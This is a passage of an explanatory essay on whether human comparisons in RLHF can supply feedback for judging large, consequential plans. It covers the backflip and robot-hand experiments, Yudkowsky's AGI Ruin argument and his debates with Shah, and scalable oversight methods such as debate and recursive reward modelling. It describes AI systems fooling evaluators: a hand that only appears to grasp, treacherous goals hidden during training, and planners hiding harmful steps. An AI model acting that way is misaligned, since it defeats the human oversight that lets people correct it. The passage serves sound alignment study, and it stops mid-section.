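# Whether human comparisons of simple tasks can supply feedback for judging consequential plans

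## How comparison training works, and what makes a plan consequential

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of AI outputs and pick the better one in each pair. A separate model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. The method's early successes were with simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many of people's choices in RLHF are quick and concern short pieces of work. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such choices could also produce a model that can judge plans well when their effects are large, slow and perhaps irreversible.

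### The training loop

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that writes good summaries. A rule for what counts as a good summary is hard to write, and paying people to write thousands of model summaries is expensive. The developer can instead ask people to choose the better of two summaries, which is easier. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the practical reason for collecting such choices is that annotators are often better at picking between two answers than at writing one.

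The chatbot, called the policy in this setting, produces two summaries of the same page. A person reads both and picks one, and this choice is recorded as a comparison. Once there are enough comparisons, the developer uses them to fit a reward model, also called the learned judge, which gives each output a single number. Fitting adjusts the reward model so that the outputs people preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The reward model can score summaries that nobody has read, so it takes the person's place while the policy writes many thousands of new ones. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Eventually the policy writes summaries unlike any in the early comparisons, so people compare some of those too, and the process repeats.

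The link between numbers and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If a and b have equal scores, the model predicts that people will pick a 50% of the time. If a scores one point higher, the prediction is 73%, because exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. A two-point lead gives 88%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

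Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If one option scores one point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks the higher-scoring option and 1.31 when they pick the lower-scoring one. The unexpected choice pushes the scores about 2.7 times as hard as the expected one.

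The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, therefore calls the reward model a proxy. It recommends testing the reward model on comparisons kept out of its training and on the behaviour it leads to, instead of reading its score as an absolute measure of value.

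A further consequence, more important for large plans, is that the size of a score difference depends on how consistently people choose one output over the other, not on how much is at stake. If nine readers in ten prefer the summary without a spelling mistake, the formula puts the two summaries 2.2 points apart. If one of two dam designs has a fatal flaw that no reviewer notices, and the reviewers split evenly on other grounds, the difference is zero.

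*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on comparisons alone can leave a model well short of the best attainable one, even with unlimited computing power and unlimited, error-free comparisons, including fresh ones throughout training. The proof borrows from voting theory, where ranked ballots, like comparisons, do not record how strongly people prefer one option to another. The result leaves open how often training falls that far short in practice.

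### The backflip and the robot hand

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) applied this loop to modern neural networks, which controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. People compared video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then answered each query in three to five seconds on average. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, which capped the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring clip at 95%, however large its lead.

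The researchers first tried tasks that already had a scoring rule, which they hid from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to matching ordinary training on the rule itself. For the backflip, which had no such rule, they compared clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. The policy had about 70 hours of simulated experience over that period, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule for the backflip by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip.

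So the method produced what its designers wanted, a behaviour that people could recognise but not easily specify. The same experiments also showed some of its limits. Once a clip was long enough to follow, the time people needed to judge it grew roughly in proportion to its length. In the game Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to evaluate. They also tried gathering comparisons only at the start of training instead of throughout, with a program answering the queries in place of a human. The policy for Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, so rallies went on indefinitely. This was an early case of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while real quality falls.

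*Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a later experiment that used 300 human queries to train the same robot, Hopper, to do several backflips in each jump. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed to teach even the double flip, because no single moment shows how many rotations the robot has completed. A reward model that took in the history succeeded. The steps of a plan also depend on what came before, since a step that is sensible after one beginning may be ruinous after another. The experiment suggests that a reward model can handle some of this if its designers build it to. The human part of the task was still easy, though, because anyone can count two flips.

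The best-known failure from the 2017 work involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy instead learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the evaluator's screen. The evaluators approved, and training reinforced the behaviour. The reward model had correctly learned what people would approve, but the people were mistaken about the ground truth, meaning the real state of affairs that a judgement is supposed to track. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see, and concluded more generally that the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct.

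The researchers could fix this because they could find out where the hand really was. Someone who compares two plans before either is carried out has no similar way to check their outcomes.

### Comparisons in training today

Comparisons have since become one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated through 2026, divides the training that follows a language model's initial training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning uses examples to teach the model to answer questions. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons, sometimes with a reward model and sometimes by training the language model on them directly. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no reward model where a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum or whether code passes its tests.

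The datasets have also grown. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model, while Tülu 3, a 2024 open recipe that Lambert helped to write, used about a million preference pairs. People no longer supply all the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers as sources. One recent learned judge, the subject of *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), draws on a pool of about 109,000 pairs. Some come from professional annotators who wrote out reasons for each answer. Others pair a working program with a copy in which someone has deliberately put a bug, so the right answer is certain from how the pair was made and doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

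Researchers have begun to collect comparisons of longer work. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses people's choices between whole research reports to train a model that writes grading criteria for each question. Grades based on these criteria agreed with people on about 65% of pairs held back for testing. Guessing would give 50%, and general-purpose criteria did hardly better. The 65% figure alone does not separate the grader's mistakes from disagreements among the people. Either way, a research report is much harder to grade reliably than a backflip, even though it is only a document that a reader can finish in an afternoon.

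Current training therefore uses comparisons for qualities that no program can check, such as the merit of a large plan. A program that computes verifiable rewards can check whether a schedule adds up or a simulation runs, but not whether the plan is a good idea.

### What makes a plan consequential

A developer could show a person two summaries of a single page and ask which is better. The developer could ask the same question about two ten-year plans for a country's power grid, each of which sets out where to build lines and power stations, what to close and how much to borrow. The answers would look the same in the data.

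A person can judge the summaries just by reading the page, but judging the grid plans requires some knowledge of electrical engineering, demand forecasting, finance and planning law, and few people know enough about all four. Comparing the plans also takes longer. If an engineer needed a week to compare two of them properly, 900 comparisons, the number used to train the backflip, would take that engineer about 18 years.

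The outcomes also arrive at different times. A clip of a backflip shows its own result, and a reader can immediately check a summary against the original text. The grid plan's results come in over a decade, long after the reward model has learned from the comparison. And the country builds only the plan it chose, so nobody can see how the rejected one would have gone or fully check the comparison against ground truth.

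Wrongly approving a consequential plan can also do serious harm. One mistaken answer about a backflip is one of 900, and the others outweigh it. Training can succeed despite such errors if they are scattered, as it assumes when it treats one answer in ten as random. It can't correct an error that most judges share, as the robot hand showed, and an error of that kind in an approved grid plan could cause blackouts for millions of people and irreversible power station closures.

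A consequential plan is a plan of many steps whose effects are large, become known late, and may not be reversible, and which takes unusual skill to judge. A task can have some of these features without the others. A difficult mathematical proof takes great skill to judge, but a wrong verdict does little harm and others can correct it. It takes years to learn whether an orchard was planted sensibly, but a mistake affects only one orchard. The features also call for different remedies. Expert help may make up for a lack of skill, but it doesn't shorten the delay. Being able to halt a plan halfway reduces the harm from a wrong approval, but it doesn't make the right answer easier to see.

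A pivotal act, a term used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the far end of the scale. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he uses the term for one very large task, performed with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He uses it to indicate how much power such an act would need and says that he does not advocate it. The term is contested. One contributor to *pivotal acts means something specific*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that it draws an artificial line through the space of possible actions and encourages people to favour heroic ones. The three differences from a backflip do not depend on that line. A power grid has them to a considerable degree and a pivotal act to an extreme degree, and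 a failed pivotal act might also leave nobody to learn from it.

### An accurate judge and a well-behaved system

People arguing about such plans often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the judge's verdicts stay accurate, meaning that when it compares two grid plans, it gives the higher score to the one that would turn out better. The second is whether the trained system stays well-behaved when it carries out a plan.

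Suppose a reward model ranks written grid plans perfectly, and a policy trained on its scores has learned to write plans that score highly. If the government then put it in charge of construction, the policy would take thousands of actions that no one had ever scored, with money, contracts and control systems that it never had in training. Its record of writing good plans would be weak evidence of how it would act there. Conversely, a system might follow every approved instruction, stop when its operators ask and conceal nothing, and still black out a region because the people and the reward model had approved a bad plan.

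A developer can estimate a judge's accuracy by testing it on pairs where the better answer is already known. To learn how the system behaves, someone has to watch it act in conditions like those of its eventual use. The judge's accuracy still affects the system's behavior, because the policy learns from the judge's scores during training, including the wrong ones. For example, after evaluators misread a video, the policy learned to make the hand only appear to grasp.

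Researchers take four positions on consequential plans. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers cannot get feedback on the plans that matter most, because they can train an AI only where failure is survivable, and its good behaviour would then have to carry over to conditions where failure is not. Researchers who work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided, hold that people can assess a large plan in parts with help from AI assistants. Others hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a judge trained only on tasks that people can mark reliably also judges well on tasks that they cannot. The fourth position is to avoid the single large plan and take smaller steps that people can judge. Andrew Critch takes a similar approach in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which proposes that humanity could reach safety through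 many acts by many people and institutions.

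## The case that the feedback cannot reach such plans

Yudkowsky's position is the most pessimistic of the four. His argument about human feedback is spread across *AGI Ruin*, which he calls a poorly organised list. He sets a low bar for success and would accept an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work) that completed its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also does not think the problem is impossible in principle. If people had a century and could retry after every failure, he expects that they would find out which ideas worked. But he argues that they must succeed on the first critical try, the first use of a system in conditions where nobody could survive or repair a failure.

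### The premises

Six of his claims, put in order, make up the argument about feedback:

1. Someone must use a powerful AI to carry out a pivotal act, because otherwise another developer will soon build an AI that destroys the world (item 6 of the essay).
2. No weak, safe version of such an act exists. Stopping every other developer takes an AI too powerful to be safe merely through weakness (item 7).
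3. Developers can train only where failures do not kill them, so the good behaviour they train must carry over to very different conditions (items 10 to 12).
4. People who rate outputs make regular, predictable errors, and a system that learns their ratings faithfully learns the errors too (item 20).
5. People cannot foresee all the effects of a powerful AI's plan, because the AI considers options that they don't and the plan works through a world they only partly understand (items 28 and 29).
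6. No plan is both checkable by people and strong enough to be a pivotal act (item 30).

If all six claims are true, people can't reliably compare the plans that matter most, and they can't count on training with safer comparisons to make up for that inability.

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs to gauge how much power a pivotal act would take, though he calls it a mild overestimate. He tests proposals for making AI safe by asking how each one would work on a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He says many proposals fail this test because either the system could not do anything so powerful or the method would not easily control one that could. He imagines nanomachines, machines built on the scale of molecules, searching the world for the chips. That would be needlessly hard to do safely, and in 2021 he said he had an easier act in mind, which he did not name.

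Yudkowsky denies that a weak version of the decisive act exists, because people would not need to wait for AI to carry it out. If they can't do it today, he argues, they need a system that can work out things they could not. As an example of an act that is too weak, he describes having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records how far eight members of that team agreed with his list, speaking for themselves and not for the company. One member wrote that most of them probably thought it unlikely that a single decisive act by a small group would be necessary.

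### Errors that more comparisons do not remove

Scattered mistakes do little harm to a reward model. Suppose 101 reviewers compare two grid plans, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the worse plan plays down the cost of closing old power stations, and this makes each reviewer 60% likely to prefer it, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula scores the worse plan about 0.4 points higher, and collecting more answers only makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

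Yudkowsky argues that better machine learning does not help either, because the most accurate account of people's answers includes their errors. A more capable model given the same answers will therefore predict the errors more accurately. In February 2022 he gave the example of people who weigh losses differently from equal gains. Their ratings would contain that bias, and a system that ran more experiments on them would confirm that the bias was part of what they reward. He takes this to an extreme in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that a sufficiently powerful system could get the highest ratings by deceiving its raters or replacing them.

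Errors regular enough for a model to learn may also be regular enough for researchers to notice and correct, as OpenAI did with the robot hand. Someone who knew that reviewers overlook closure costs could likewise put them on the first page. But researchers usually discover such errors by comparing judgements with outcomes. The outcome of a consequential plan comes too late for that, so an error particular to such plans could go unnoticed throughout training.

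### Which premises the conclusion needs

The claims about pivotal acts concern which plans are at stake, not the judge or the trained system. Without them, developers could reject any plan they could not judge, and would lose whatever good it might have done. The claims about rating errors, foresight and checking concern the judge. The need to train in safe conditions mainly concerns the trained system, but it also affects the learned judge, which is a model trained on some examples and applied to others.

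To supply feedback for judging consequential plans, people could compare the plans directly, or they could compare smaller things and rely on training to generalize to the plans. Yudkowsky needs item 30, or something close to it, to rule out direct comparison. He also needs to show that training on smaller comparisons won't generalize to consequential plans, which the six premises do not establish. Items 10 to 12 establish only that it would have to generalize across a large change in conditions.

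Those items do explain why the change would be so large. As Yudkowsky put it in 2021, developers cannot have an AI build a billion nanosystems and mark the ones that wiped out humanity as bad. Nobody would be left to do the marking after the first such failure. Even without the danger, practice runs would cost too much, and other people would notice a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs. A system also gains new options as it becomes more intelligent, so its growth is itself a change in conditions. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes a related argument about scientific projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. An AI that could do such work would have to learn new facts and skills while doing it, so its abilities would no longer be the ones that developers had tested.

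### Whether the lesson carries over

Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued about the indirect way in an online conversation in November 2021. Shah imagined a capable system that had learned from games, text, images and simple robot tasks. Its developers would then ask it to reply to tweets, emails and messages. Users would say whether the replies were good, perhaps through comparisons like those in the 2017 robot experiments. The training would cover many kinds of situation but would never include building nanosystems.

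Shah was not confident either way about whether this was safe. He said that if what people want is a natural enough idea, the system might learn it from the safe examples alone. Yudkowsky expected the system's skill to carry over, but not its corrigibility, meaning its willingness to accept correction and shutdown.

*AGI Ruin* gives a reason for expecting this difference. Training can correct a false belief because it leads the system to make wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong goal may still behave well in every training case, leaving nothing to correct. For example, one system might answer emails helpfully because it wants to help, and another because it wants approval. If both write the same replies, people comparing those replies cannot tell which system has which goal.

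*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why alignment is hard, applies this to systems that behave well until they have an opportunity to do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's behaviour is nice and will stay nice, 10% is treacherous (nice only until such an opportunity comes), and 30% is unpleasant. Training on human feedback removes the unpleasant part. The people giving feedback cannot tell the other two parts apart, so the ratio between them stays at six to one, and the treacherous part grows from 10% to about 14% of the model's behaviour.

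The essay is nonetheless fairly relaxed about the niceness of recent language models. They learned most of their behaviour from human writing, where kindness is not usually a trick, so they start with a good ratio. The essay expects the ratio to get worse when developers reward success at tasks by any means, and it expects later kinds of AI that do not learn by imitation to lack this advantage altogether, but it is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

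These arguments explain why comparisons might fail to prevent a bad goal, but not how likely a bad goal is. Shah made this point repeatedly in 2021. He often agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving some problem Yudkowsky described, but did not agree that people were almost certain to die without a solution. He later told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's, but he finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a great deal of work on preventing it.

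Shah doubts that failure is nearly certain, but he still sees a lot of risk. In comments on the 2021 conversation, he considered a scenario in which developers make AI systems more capable and train them through debates, with no extra safeguards. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 30%, and called the figure very unstable. Yudkowsky's prediction of failure is therefore much harder to defend than the weaker claim that success on emails would not justify trusting the system with a pivotal act.

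### Checking a plan whose author knows more

In item 30, Yudkowsky argues against comparing such plans directly. If people can't perform a pivotal act now, he reasons, the AI that plans one must know something they don't, at least that a certain sequence of actions produces the result they want. They therefore can't work out all the effects of that sequence from their own knowledge, so they can't check the plan.

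A plan can be checkable even if its author knows something the checker does not. Yudkowsky himself gave an example in a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. He imagined that aliens would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a difficult problem in number theory. An AI that found the proof would know something mathematicians did not, but a program could still check each step. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world. He denies that any real pivotal act is so easy to check.

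Another of his examples, the air conditioner, is closer to the real difficulty. Someone from the thirteenth century could study its complete design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the cooling depends on physical laws they don't know. But they could switch it on and feel the air, or learn the physics with a teacher and enough time. Not knowing the physics prevents them from checking the design only if they can neither try the machine nor learn enough before they have to decide.

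People can rarely try out a consequential plan in full, but they can sometimes still learn what they need to know about it. For example, if a grid plan relied on an unfamiliar way of forecasting demand, engineers could test the method on data from past years. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example offers much less chance of this. He describes megabytes of instructions telling tiny manipulators where to put trillions of atoms, and says no human could check what all of them were for.

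Item 30 also refers to people working out *all* the results of a plan, which is more than they usually need. Nobody knows every result of an ordinary grid plan. Reviewers mainly have to rule out the disastrous ones, and they can rule out some without understanding everything. For example, they could require the old power stations to stay open until the new lines had worked through a winter. A pivotal act leaves less room for such conditions, because it has to succeed against people who would try to stop it.

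The rest of Yudkowsky's support for item 30 depends on the intentions of the plan's author. He points out that nobody could guarantee that they fully understood a plan's effects if an equally intelligent human had written it to fool them. Suppose that a plan has 1,000 steps and reviewers can properly check 990 of them. If an honest author gets one step in a thousand wrong, there is about a 1% chance of an error among the other ten. A hostile author who needs one harmful step will put it among those ten. So whether people can safely approve the plan depends on the trained system that wrote it as well as on how well they judge.

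Item 30 is therefore false as a general rule about authors who know more than their readers, but it is plausible for plans that people cannot rehearse or learn to understand in time, especially if the author might be hostile. A plan to burn all GPUs with nanomachines would probably be such a plan.

### Plans that the AI does not carry out

Developers might try to limit the danger by having the AI write plans and leaving people to carry them out. Ngo suggested this in 2021, and Shah discussed it with Yudkowsky when summarising the debate for a newsletter. Yudkowsky replied that it would not be a significant improvement, because the danger lies in the plan itself. The plans would have to be powerful enough to save the world, since an AI whose plans were too weak to have large effects would make no strategic difference. If the AI had planned for a goal other than the one people meant, and they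 did not understand the plan, carrying it out could still kill them.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* traces the danger to the search for a powerful plan. The AI has to look for actions that would achieve something difficult, and it is hard to specify the search so that it excludes actions that would kill everyone. This is equally a problem whether the AI prints its plan or acts on it.

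Shah agreed that high-impact plans require this kind of reasoning and that it is frightening, but disagreed about how much the restriction would help. To cause extinction, a written plan has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out do not realise what it will do. The restriction therefore raises the level of intelligence an AI would need to fool them. Shah thought such limits had a reasonable chance of preventing extinction up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act requires.

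Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Shah had thought Yudkowsky meant that any plan for building nanosystems would be dangerous, whoever wrote it. He asked whether a human with enhanced intelligence could write a plan to help an alien civilisation while remaining open to the aliens' corrections. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he could help the aliens but would not be motivated to. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer about the aliens in one of his stories.

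Shah concluded that Yudkowsky's worry was about a badly motivated planner. Such a superintelligence would choose a plan that convinced its readers, so letting people read the plan would add no safety. Soares agreed that a powerful system that only produced plans for a given goal, and did so corrigibly, would mostly solve the problem, but he considered it very hard to direct a powerful system to that task.

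Reading a plan can still help if the planner's motives are uncertain and it is not much better at planning than its readers are at checking. Shah thought an AI capable of a pivotal act might meet these conditions, while Yudkowsky thought it would be far too capable. Neither had a measurement to settle this. Ngo said his own debate with Yudkowsky had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate.

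### The essay contest

In 2025 Yudkowsky gave the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer a hypothetical example that does not involve nanomachines or pivotal acts. Suppose that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, holds essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong about AI, and the judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them that the risk is even smaller than they thought. If the judges are wrong, Yudkowsky asked, how could the organisation use their verdicts to train an AI with better views on alignment than its own?

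Ordinary comparison training would not supply the feedback needed to judge consequential plans. The reward model would learn to give reassuring essays high scores, and the policy would learn to write more of them. Real judges are right about some questions and wrong about others, and their comparisons do not record which are which. Reversing every verdict would produce a perfect judge only if the judges were always wrong, and someone would have to know that they were. Someone who already knew which essays were wrong would have little use for the judges.

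Open Philanthropy held a contest of this kind, in which judges gave 67% of the weight to how far an essay uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs about the probability of AGI by 2043 or the threat it might pose. An essay could do well by persuading them of something false. The winning entries were more sceptical about AI risk than the organisation was, which is weak evidence that the judges were rewarding errors, because they had asked for the best challenges to the organisation's view. One of its staff also wrote that sceptical winners should not be surprising and that the entries had not changed the organisation's views very much.

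Yudkowsky's question shows how feedback could fail solely because the judges' opinions are wrong, even if the essays are harmless, the AI does exactly what its training rewarded, and its later questions resemble its training questions. In response, Clymer proposes training the AI to imitate how people improve their views over time instead of the views they hold now.

### Before and after

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the problem of the first critical try as a gap between before and after an AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone. Engineers can study and fix failures that happen before that point, but a failure after it leaves nobody to make repairs. Engineers therefore have to develop methods on weaker AIs that will still work on one that strong.

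The argument applies even if no one attempts a pivotal act, because an AI could become able to overpower people while doing some other task. People might have correctly approved a million plans from systems that could not overpower them. The next plan could come from one that can, and their record would include no cases like it.

In the 2021 conversation, Shah separated two versions of this idea. He accepted that people would die if they failed to align the first superintelligence they could not control. He mostly rejected the claim that experiments on controllable systems would reveal almost nothing about that situation. Yudkowsky replied that researchers do learn something from early failures. When the 1956 Dartmouth summer project failed to produce strong AI, the researchers learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it.

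Yudkowsky and Soares often explain why they expect the methods to fail by comparing AI training to natural selection. Selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans did not end up with that goal and later invented contraception. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes the comparison. Natural selection could not point human motives directly at genetic fitness. Current AIs, by contrast, need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. The essay accepts that an AI could understand honesty without wanting to be honest.

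If that is right, the methods have a better chance of working than the comparison with evolution suggests. Developers would still have to find out, before the AI became dangerous, whether honesty was one of its motives or only something it understood. Other critics deny that the gap is so sharp, arguing that if abilities grow gradually, the last systems people can safely test will closely resemble the first ones they cannot test safely.

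## The case for judging large plans in parts with AI help

Item 30 of *AGI Ruin* supposes that people have to work out a plan's results from their own knowledge. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who both worked on the backflip experiment, and Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, expect people to have help. The board of a power company already has help judging a ten-year plan, because it reads reports from engineers who look at the lines and accountants who look at the borrowing. The three have proposed ways for AI systems to do more of this work, while people make only the judgements they can make well.

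In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied to Yudkowsky, who had dismissed the idea that a system could practise safe tasks millions of times and then safely build nanotechnology. Christiano thinks this objection ignores the kind of system that developers are likely to build. He expects the first AI systems with very large effects to learn smaller tasks that give quick feedback, then combine those skills in big projects that at first involve many people. He says he states most of his disagreements without argument, so the support for this one has to come from the methods and from experiments.

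### Three methods applied to one plan

Suppose someone has to choose between two ten-year plans for a power grid. Plan A closes the coal stations early and relies on a new undersea cable. Plan B keeps them open longer and costs more.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which systems trained on easier judgements help people to make harder ones. The developer first trains an assistant to summarise costs, using comparisons that people can already make, such as which of two summaries of a cost table is better. People then compare plans for one town's network, while the assistant summarises the costs and points out odd assumptions. Those comparisons train a system that can analyse town networks, which then helps people to compare plans for a region. After a few more rounds, people may have enough help to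 compare plans A and B. Each round uses the same training loop as the backflip, but the evaluators have better assistants.

Leike and colleagues use the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Judging a whole novel is slow, but an assistant could summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar, tasks that are all easier than writing the book. They also hope the method will work for tasks with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. But an assistant can't shorten the delay, so people would have to judge the assistant's forecast of the gene's effects.

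Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones until a person can answer each of them. To find out whether plan A would keep the lights on in its fourth winter, someone might ask how much power the country will need on the coldest evening, how much the stations can supply, and how much of that supply could fail. Each question splits again until its answer is in a single table that a person can read in a few minutes. The small answers are then combined to answer the larger questions. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei based a training method called iterated amplification on this idea. A person answers a question with help from several copies of an AI, and the AI learns to give the same answer by itself. The improved AI then helps with harder questions. The researchers tried the method only on simple algorithmic tasks.

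In debate, one model defends plan A, another defends plan B, and a person decides who won. The model defending B might claim that the cable will be late. When its opponent cites the builder's guarantee, it quotes a clause that cancels the guarantee if there is a planning dispute. The person has to read that clause instead of the whole contract. Training rewards each model for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win, because the opponent could expose a lie.

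They also had a mathematical reason to expect a lot from debate. Let φ(x) mean that a person can see that plan x is good. Ordinary comparison training needs a plan for which φ(x) is true. In a debate, the person only has to decide whether plan x survives a particular objection y, and a good plan survives every objection that the opponent could raise:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In words, the claim is that some plan x survives every objection y. Replies and further objections add more layers. Complexity theory describes how many more problems this structure lets a judge settle when the judge has time only for quick checks. If someone hands over a solution, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, such as whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. If two perfect players debate instead, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe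 is far larger. Real models are not perfect players, so the proof shows only what debate could achieve at best.

### Summaries of books that the judges had not read

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of judging in parts, which Christiano and Leike managed at OpenAI. The team trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and kept going until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. They judged each attempt only against the text it summarised, which was either a passage or a group of earlier summaries.

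This saved a lot of time. A person took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, which together was over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took.

The researchers tested the final summaries on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, and human summaries sometimes received the same ratings. But the model's average was well below the human average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

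Training the model with feedback on only the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them worked about as well as training it with feedback at every level. But its summaries of whole books got lower ratings than its work on any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes at each level carried into the next.

Dividing the task caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person judging the summary against that passage could easily have approved it. Wu and colleagues thought that letting the judges look back at the original text might have helped. A grid reviewer could similarly open the cable contract whenever a summary of it seemed odd, but they would first have to notice that it was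 odd.

The readers could grade the final summaries because the books already had endings. Nobody can read ahead to the fourth winter of plan A.

### Debates about a story that the judge cannot see

AI assistants can be useful even if they make mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people consult an unreliable chatbot about difficult questions. With its help, participants did much better than the chatbot alone and much better than they did unaided. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of its users and that of experts. Researchers check the users' answers against the experts' answers or an existing answer key.

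In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created such a gap by hiding a science fiction story from the judge. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for different answers to a question about it in three rounds, with up to 150 words from each side per round. The judge saw only the question, both answers and the debate. For comparison, the researchers also tried consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is right half the time, while the judge asks it questions.

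| Help for the judge | Correct answers, human judges | Correct answers, model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories got 89% of the questions right, so debate brought people who could not read them almost to the same level. The judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. Excluding judgements made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. That would be valuable for consequential plans, because people could withhold approval whenever they were unsure.

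The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. Model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in sessions with a single consultant, where nobody could contradict a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

Debate worked here partly because the models could quote the story and a program checked every quotation. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Debaters arguing about plan A could quote its contracts, engineering tests and past electricity prices, but they would have nothing to quote about the weather or the government in the plan's seventh year, which may matter just as much.

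The human judges in this experiment made most of their mistakes when the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Stronger models might do better, and the models that debated in 2023 and 2024 are much weaker than today's, so the exact percentages are out of date.

### Judges who lack skill

Hiding a story from a judge makes the judge less informed but no worse at reasoning. Most people who would judge a grid plan lack engineering skill as well as information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports Google DeepMind's tests of gaps in both information and skill. The team, which included Rohin Shah, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2021 conversation, used weaker models as judges on 128 questions from each of nine sets. The sets covered mathematics, logic, science, reading and images.

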